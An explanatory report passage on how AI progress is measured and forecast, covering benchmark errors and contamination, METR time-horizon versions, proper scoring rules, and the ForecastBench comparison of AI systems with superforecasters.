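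One possible explanation is that a developer trained on the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* warned that this kind of distortion would be easy and might even happen by accident. In 2025 the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all with public topics. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for most of the difference. Those were a handful of machine learning problems that reward repeated optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. METR took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect its estimates.

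Sometimes the benchmark contains mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest section, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. A wrong answer key limits the score a system can get. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the problems, a system that solves every problem correctly scores 90%, so a forecast of 95% cannot come true.

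SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. It gives a model 500 real software issues and runs tests on the model's fixes. OpenAI created it in 2024 by hiring developers to remove bad problems from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems where it expected to find faults, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362.

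The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so it is unclear whether a given score is too low or too high. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's detailed evidence is useful, but its models compete on both benchmarks, so someone without a competing model should also check which problems it rejects.

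### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores on one day

A model's benchmark score can change even when nobody has made an error. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently AI systems learn to act in unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness and 62.7% in the Standard harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The Standard harness is neutral between developers, but competitors had no access to the Provider Adapter harness.

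A forecast that AI would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 is true based on the 99.9% score in one harness, but still open based on the 62.7% score in the other. The higher score is the relevant one if the forecaster meant that some AI system would solve the puzzles with whatever software its developer builds around it. If the forecast was about how Astra compares with other models or with last year's, the harness has to stay the same, so the 62.7% score should count.

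Neither score is enough to determine whether Astra is AGI, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it might be. ARC Prize pointed out that closed, deterministic puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity.

### Linking an old version to a new one

A benchmark can also become too easy before a long-range forecast reaches its deadline. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best systems score so high that the test can no longer tell them apart. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated.

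METR's January update, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A question about whether GPT-5's horizon had passed three hours would resolve No under version 1.0 and Yes under version 1.1.

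If every horizon had grown by the same factor, converting old figures into new ones would be easy. Costa tested this on seven models that METR had measured with both versions, by fitting

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon).

A slope b of 1 would mean a single conversion factor works for every model. Costa found 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a rise from one hour to eight on the old version corresponds to about a twelvefold rise on the new one. He had only seven models, but the slope stayed above 1.12 whichever one he left out. He also treated the old figures as exact, which tends to make the estimated slope too small.

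The difference directly affects trend forecasts. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the new trend line reuses the old figures for the earliest models, which METR did not retest.

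To link two versions properly, the tester has to run the same models on both, or keep a core of identical tasks in both. The models should come from several developers and cover the full range of old scores, since a link based on weak models may not hold for strong ones. The analysis should allow for error in both scores. Costa calculates that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

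METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the leading models at release to affect the trend. If testers wait until a benchmark is saturated, the models they need to link its scores to a new benchmark may no longer be available.

Analysts also have to choose a scale for comparing scores. Costa compared six models on the 57-subject test MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the slope was 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that a simple shift would give. It was 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the percentages. Analysts who try all three can pick the result they like, so they should specify the scale in their plan before the data come in. Even a perfect fit would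 not make the two tests the same, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning.

### How much of the record comes from METR

The two links were part of a wider audit. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but found the data could not support the analysis. He then recorded what was available on 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (anyone can download the model).

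One common kind of forecast relates the computing power used to train a model to what the model can do, so it needs measures of both for the same systems. In Costa's record, 43 systems had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. All the open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The gaps follow from what companies disclose, so an analyst cannot treat the missing figures as random.

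Costa also counted 71 quantitative results, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, and found that 52 (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks, software and reviewers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 52 independent results. If METR's task lengths are systematically wrong, all 52 are wrong in the same direction.

The 73.2% probably overstates METR's share, because it seems to include two results, the 50% and 80% horizons, for each of 26 systems. Counting each system once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%. Costa also chose systems partly to suit his planned analysis, which used METR's data, and he stresses that the sample is not a census. The absence of open-weight models with a time horizon also reflects the sample, since METR's update log lists several it measured in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, before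 it moved to version 1.1.

The audit is a single-author preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Costa has released the data and code, so others can check the counts. The main conclusion is that forecasters who want a long, consistent series of measurements rely heavily on one organisation, and this does not depend on the exact percentages.

METR has since changed its tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff considered useful.

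Tasks like this address a common criticism of the older tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. But METR's staff, who run the tests, now also judge whether an evaluation is useful. That is a matter of opinion, so a forecast that resolves by their verdict is closer to a panel question than to a test with an answer key.

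### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding at about the same time, and in January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

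Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from access without training on the problems, for example by trying several versions of a model or harness on them and reporting the best score. Outsiders could distinguish this from a real advance only by testing the model on problems the developer has never had access to.

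In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. A question about whether o3 would pass 20% would have resolved Yes on OpenAI's figure and No on Epoch's. OpenAI's December score may still have been accurate. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different set of problems, possibly an earlier version with 180 problems rather than the 290 in Epoch's. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

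Epoch later published the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld 20 problems. Withholding material is an improvement, but sets this small can reveal only a large advantage from having seen the other problems. If a model can solve half of all problems of this kind, its score on 20 of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If a model scored 60% on the problems OpenAI had seen and 50% on the others, the difference could easily be due to chance.

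### Keeping a benchmark usable

The people who run a benchmark and the people who write questions about it can prevent many of these disputes:

- The question names the version, harness, computing budget and treatment of cheating. If the tester publishes several scores, as ARC Prize did for Astra, it also says which one counts.
- The threshold lies well inside the range that the test can measure. METR has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1, so a question about 32 hours needed a different test or a fallback from then on.
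- The question sets a date after which corrections no longer change the outcome. The platform can still publish what the corrected figure would have implied, so that anyone studying the track record can see how many outcomes depended on an error.
- The tester runs old and new versions side by side while the old models are still available. Costa suggests retesting a fixed group of open-weight models each time, because no company can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.
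- Someone other than the developers keeps a private set of tasks, large enough to show a meaningful difference from the public ones. Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to pay for this kind of testing outside the AI companies.
- The benchmark's owner discloses who paid for it and who has seen the answers before anyone contributes a problem or makes a forecast.
- A second group measures some of the same models with its own tasks. If METR and another tester both found that horizons were doubling every four months, the result would be less likely to come from METR's choice of tasks.

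## Scoring forecasts and comparing forecasters

Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only q, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

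log score = −ln q.

Lower is better here too, and always answering 50% scores 0.69.

Suppose two invented forecasters, Ruth and Omar, answer three questions in January about what AI systems will do by December.

| Question | Outcome | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will any model pass 90% on a certain coding benchmark? | Yes | 80% | 95% |
| Will any model's 80% time horizon pass 12 hours? | No | 60% | 90% |
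| Will an AI system run a shop at a profit for six months? | No | 10% | 10% |
| Mean Brier score | | 0.137 | 0.274 |
| Mean log score | | 0.415 | 0.820 |

Both forecasters gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on two of the three questions. Omar scored worse because he was nearly certain of the wrong answer on the third, and he would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

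The rules differ most on extreme forecasts. If Omar had answered 100% to the question about time horizons, his Brier score would have risen from 0.81 to 1. His log score would have become infinite, and his average would have stayed infinite however well he did on later questions. Anyone who uses the log score therefore has to limit forecasts to a range, such as 0.1% to 99.9%.

### Forecasts given as ranges

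Questions about a quantity need a different rule. Suppose Ruth and Omar also forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Ruth's median is 6 hours, and she is 80% sure the answer will lie between 4 and 8. Omar's median is 8 hours and his 80% range is 3 to 14. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the range).

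A wide range costs points, and so does a miss. The weighted interval score combines K such ranges with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½).

Here K is 1 and α is 0.2. If the horizon turns out to be 12 hours, Ruth's interval score is 4 + 10 × 4 = 44, and her WIS is (3 + 4.4)/1.5, or 4.9. Omar's WIS is (2 + 1.1)/1.5, or 2.1. If the horizon had been 6 hours, Ruth would have had the better WIS, 0.3 against Omar's 1.4, because Omar's range was wider than necessary.

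With many ranges, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score. That score takes the forecaster's whole probability distribution, works out a Brier score for every possible threshold ("above 5 hours?", "above 5.1 hours?") and adds them up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and the second term is 1 once x reaches the outcome and 0 before.

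The choice of scale affects how forecasts of any exponentially growing quantity are scored. A median forecast of 6 hours when the answer is 12 misses by 6 hours, and so does a median of 60 when the answer is 66, but measured in doublings the errors are 1 and 0.14. If the organiser scores in hours, the latest and longest time horizons will dominate forecasters' overall scores, so forecasters should know the scale before they answer.

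### Why honesty pays

All these scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If Ruth believes an event has probability p and reports f, she expects a Brier score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports f expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if f equals p. If she believes there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to do something dangerous, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 30% and 0.25 if she reports 10%. The expected log score, −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is also lowest when f = p.

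Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the score were the absolute error |f − o|, Ruth would expect an error of 0.42 for her honest 30% forecast but only 0.30 for answering zero. A tournament with that rule would reward people for answering zero whenever they thought an event less likely than not. Even with a proper rule, paying only the winner can make an extreme forecast that is probably wrong a better bet than an honest one.

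### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Statisticians often call this ability "resolution", but "discrimination" is clearer when "resolution" also means settling a question.

To separate the two, an analyst groups together the questions on which a forecaster gave the same probability. If ō is the share of all questions that resolved Yes, then

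mean Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + calibration error − discrimination.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and the share of events in that group that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and ō, the share of all events that happened.

If 40 of 100 AI questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.24. A second forecaster gives 70% to 50 of the questions, of which 35 resolve Yes, and 10% to the other 50, of which five resolve Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.15. A third sorts the questions the same way but answers 50% instead of 70%, and scores 0.17. The 0.02 difference between the second and third forecasters is entirely calibration error.

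That timidity is fairly easy to fix, because anyone who knows the forecaster's record can adjust the numbers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling, a standard adjustment of this sort, improved the Brier score of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because the forecaster has to learn something about the events.

Good calibration across many topics can also hide errors in each. A forecaster whose probabilities are ten points too low on AI questions and ten points too high on election questions may look well calibrated overall. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (2018) adapts Brier score decomposition to tournaments that mix subjects such as regime change, financial markets and infectious disease. A track record used to judge AI forecasts should show results on AI questions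 separately.

### Losing to a straight line

A Brier score of 0.11 sounds good next to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. But that is an easy standard when a trend has held for years. A skill score compares the forecaster with a better baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / baseline's mean score).

Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse.

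Suppose a tournament asks whether each of twenty benchmark thresholds will be reached by a deadline. A baseline forecast that assumes the trend will continue gives 90% to the ten that the trend line would reach in time and 10% to the other ten. Nine of the first ten are reached and one of the second ten, so the baseline's Brier score is 0.09. Ruth also gives 10% to the second ten, but she doubts that the trend will last and gives 70% to the first ten, so she scores 0.11. Her skill is +0.56 against a coin flip and −0.22 against the baseline, which means her forecasts were more accurate than a coin flip but less accurate than extending the trend.

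The baseline, like any other forecast, has to be recorded before the outcomes are known. "The trend continues" doesn't specify which models define the trend or how much uncertainty to put around it. METR's estimate of the doubling time shifted when it revised its tasks, so an analyst who chooses between the old and new trends afterwards can make a forecaster look skilled or unskilled.

### How many questions it takes

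Even if the baseline is fair, luck can decide who comes out ahead. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and their mean Brier scores really differ by d = 0.02. The difference between their scores varies from question to question, with a standard deviation σ of 0.15. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), using a test that wrongly announces a gap 5% of the time when there is none. The number of independent questions needed is

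n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/d)² = (2.8 × 0.15/0.02)² = 21² = 441.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the gap to 0.01 would quadruple the number of questions needed to 1,764. A survey that added 18 questions a month, the number in the LEAP expert panel's first wave, would take about two years to reach 441, even if every question resolved immediately.

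Few records about AI are that long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about several kinds of risk, all resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. If σ is 0.15, 38 questions would reliably reveal only a gap of about 0.07 or more, so the two groups may differ by several times the 0.02 in the example without the tournament showing it.

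### One surprising year

The calculation assumed that questions were independent, but AI questions are far from it. One new model can raise the best scores in mathematics, coding and computer use in the same week. Some questions are almost copies of each other, since a system that passes 90% on a test has also passed 80%. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of AI systems as forecasters, has the same problem on other subjects. It asked for eight forecasts on each question drawn from a dataset, differing only in the date, and these provide less evidence than forecasts on eight separate questions.

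If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at only 0.05, 441 questions are worth about 19. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

Suppose Ruth, who expects slow progress, gives 30% to each of forty AI questions in a year, and Omar gives 60%. In a fast year, 32 resolve Yes, and Omar wins with a Brier score of 0.20 to Ruth's 0.41 (lower is better). A test that treats the questions as independent puts his lead at more than five standard errors. In a slow year, only eight resolve Yes, and Ruth wins by 0.17 to 0.32. If three years in four are slow, Ruth is the better forecaster in the long run, but anyone who has seen only the fast year will confidently pick Omar.

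Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. For example, it says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. In their view, AI capabilities are correlated, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 may be "one big correlated failure", after which accuracy should return to normal. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates works badly for AI, and that arguing from a big idea such as scaling laws may work better. The existing misses fit both explanations. Further years of underestimation would count against the first, but each year adds only roughly one observation, however many questions the tournaments include.

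An analyst can at least avoid overstating the evidence by giving clusters of related questions less weight, reporting each year separately, and resampling whole clusters instead of single questions when estimating the margin of error.

### Hard questions, late answers and blanks

Forecasters rarely answer the same questions at the same time. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues give the example of two weather forecasters, one predicting rain in Seattle and the other in Phoenix. A difference in their average scores mostly reflects which city's weather was easier to predict.

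One way to compare forecasters who answered different questions is to score each of them against the crowd or a market on the same question. Merkle and colleagues instead adapted a method that school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Their model estimates each forecaster's ability, how easy each question is, how that changes as the deadline approaches, and how well the question separates good forecasters from bad. They tried it on 241 participants in a US intelligence tournament who had answered nearly all of 133 questions.

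They chose such diligent participants partly to avoid missing answers. The model treats blanks as unrelated to what the answer would have been, which probably wasn't true in the full data because people skip questions they find hard. In 2024, ForecastBench filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd's forecast and missing dataset forecasts with 50%. Using the crowd's forecast helps anyone who would have done worse, while using 50% carries a heavy penalty on questions with an obvious answer. Whichever value the organiser uses, the record should show how many answers were filled in.

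A subtler problem is that forecasters can get worse scores for starting earlier. Suppose a question is open for a hundred days and resolves Yes. Ruth says 60% on the first day and raises it to 90% after eighty days, when there is much more news. Omar joins that day and also says 90%. If each forecaster's score is the average over the days since their first forecast, Omar gets 0.01 and Ruth gets a worse 0.13, although their forecasts were identical whenever both had one. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that the research that identified superforecasters mostly used this type of score.

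The mean daily Brier score uses the group's average forecast for the days when Omar had none. If that average was 50%, he gets 0.20 and Ruth wins. Waiting can still help a weak forecaster, because the group's average usually improves over time and counts as the forecaster's own until they make a forecast. Schuler and colleagues prefer a time-weighted score in which later errors count progressively more, because errors are less excusable when there is plenty of evidence. On 498 questions from a four-year tournament, this score separated superforecasters from other forecasters better than the alternatives did. For AI policy, it may be better to give earlier errors more weight, because a warning is most useful early. An organiser could also score everyone's forecasts at fixed times, such as twelve months and three months before the deadline.

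### How ForecastBench compares people with machines

ForecastBench is the main attempt to find out whether AI systems can forecast as well as the best people, which is itself a question about AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute releases new questions for it every two weeks. The institute generates half of them by applying templates to datasets (for example, whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month) and takes the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

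In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters clearly beat every model, and that the best models did about as well as the median member of the public. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, 0.101. This is the same 0.02 gap as in the example that needed 441 shared questions, but GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, because the superforecasters had answered theirs in July 2024, before the model existed.

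The difficulty-adjusted Brier score is meant to make such a comparison possible. For dataset questions it uses a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Models that answered both old and new questions link the rounds together, so if one of them does worse on the new set, that suggests the set is harder. For market questions the adjustment is simpler. If m is the market price on the day the forecasts are due, then

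adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)².

An adjusted score of zero means a forecaster did as well as the market, and a negative score means they did better. Dominus (2026) recomputed these scores in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with public code. On the 57 resolved market questions from their 2024 round, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The institute then adds a constant, the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, to return to the familiar scale. In the institute's own simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

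In March 2026 the institute began to publish the results on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √(mean Brier score)) × 100%.

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100%, and one who always answers 50% scores 50%. On this scale, the superforecasters' overall score, by then 0.086, became 70.6%, and the best models' 0.103 became 67.9%. The 70.6% is not the share of questions the superforecasters got right, since someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is always on the right side of 50% but scores only 51%.

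Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed in the post that the index was proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim after two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, objected. With a single question, the index is one minus the absolute error, the rule under which Ruth would have done best by answering zero. The incentive to misstate a forecast nearly disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

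The new scale also changed the forecast of when the best models would catch up with superforecasters. Fitting a straight line to the same data gave March 2027 with Brier scores and May 2027 with the index. Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence for preferring either line.

Index values from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score had stayed the same. Dominus traced the fall to the constant, which had risen by 37% as harder questions entered the pool.

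### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test because they often require judgement about unusual events.

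The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equality, but that is weak evidence that the forecasters are equal, since a small or noisy sample can give the same result when they differ. To show parity, the institute would need to decide in advance the largest gap it would treat as negligible, then show that the plausible range for the gap lies within that limit. The institute does say in its post that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

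Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute concedes that its extrapolation from that exercise becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that around eight forecasters answered each question, half the minimum for a typical client job. It also objects that AI developers now know the dataset templates and can prepare for them, and that every question is yes-or-no.

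These are good reasons to doubt that ForecastBench shows superforecasters at their best. The point about teams is less certain than it looks, since Schuler and colleagues found that teamwork may not improve foresight on their time-weighted score. And one aspect of the comparison favours the humans. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out, it sets a single model against the median of a crowd, and medians tend to beat individuals. (Cassi's system is itself an ensemble of models.)

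Good Judgment's most serious charge is copying the market price. Forecasters on the main leaderboard see a market price from ten days before the deadline, and Bastani and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.994 between that price and GPT-4.5's forecasts. Dominus calculated that submitting the price shown would score 70.9 on the market index, and submitting the live price on the due date would score 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6 in August, and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6. So copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's result, although Cassi may have started from the price, as at least some of the superforecasters did.

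Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to beating it convincingly, and neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests. Cassi's lead of 0.0047 over the superforecasters on the adjusted score is much too small to interpret. With σ at 0.15, detecting it would take about 8,000 independent questions, and the superforecasters have 57.

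Superforecasters had partly anticipated this. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Beating the score is harder than reaching the parity announced in July.

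The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for ranges. If people and machines answer the same questions on the same day, they can be compared without the chain of intermediate models. The comparison will still need enough questions, and Good Judgment will still object if the superforecasters have to work alone. Other evidence also favours the machines. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

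However, Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters, like human ones, have been too cautious on questions about AI itself. Its author asked the institute's staff whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress would help. They said that the forecaster then just gives higher estimates on every question about AI, without really working out what fast progress would imply.

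## Tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

Forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions under the same rules. Tournaments are the usual way to arrange this. An organiser recruits people, gives them questions with deadlines and resolution criteria, scores their answers as the outcomes become known, and publishes a ranking, usually with a reward for the most accurate.

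### The intelligence agencies' contest

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what calling someone an expert meant (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). Tetlock spent the next two decades collecting experts' predictions and comparing them with events. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a four-year tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) to find out which ways of collecting and combining forecasts worked best.

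In IARPA's forecasting tournament, university teams recruited their own forecasters and answered the same questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. The forecasters gave probabilities and updated them as news came in. Each team combined its members' answers into one forecast per question, which IARPA scored against the outcome.

The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Each year it ranked its volunteers by accuracy, called the top 2% "superforecasters" and had them work together in small teams. Volunteers received a modest payment for taking part, so the main rewards for accuracy were a high ranking and an invitation to join the superforecasters.

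Some people in a ranking of thousands will get near the top by luck, which can be tested by checking how the top scorers do the following year. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between one year's scores and the next is r, the same people should average 2.4r standard deviations above the mean in the second year, which is zero if the first ranking was pure luck. The superforecasters stayed ahead for several years. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times. Some of this lead may have come from working alongside other strong forecasters after they were promoted.

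Superforecasters earned that title on questions that were mostly about geopolitics and mostly resolved within a year. The title is therefore good evidence of skill at that kind of question, but forecasting AI over five or ten years involves a different subject and a much longer period.

Tournaments are only one way to collect forecasts. In a standing panel, the organiser picks the members and surveys them repeatedly, which shows how their views change. An open platform such as Metaculus lets anyone answer the questions that interest them. In a prediction market, people bet money, and the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens serves as the forecast.

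### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In mid-2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (a test covering 57 subjects). For June 2022 they expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but Steinhardt reported that the best systems had reached about 50% and 67.5%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

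According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite when it compared experts and superforecasters in the same 2022 tournament.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 domain experts and 80 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive written arguments, to encourage participants to share what they knew. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants competed in teams for money, and the plan was for the two groups to reach agreement by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. The groups still disagreed on most of the long-run risks.

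By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
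| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more on every question. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives the combined outcome a probability about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the evidence for the experts because it treats the four results as independent. All four came from a few years of rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to a single result that the experts considered more likely than the superforecasters did.

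Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts lost their advantage partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

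In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The two groups of experts were presumably different people, but the pattern suggests another explanation for the AI results. People who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI's case those expectations happened to be closer to the truth.

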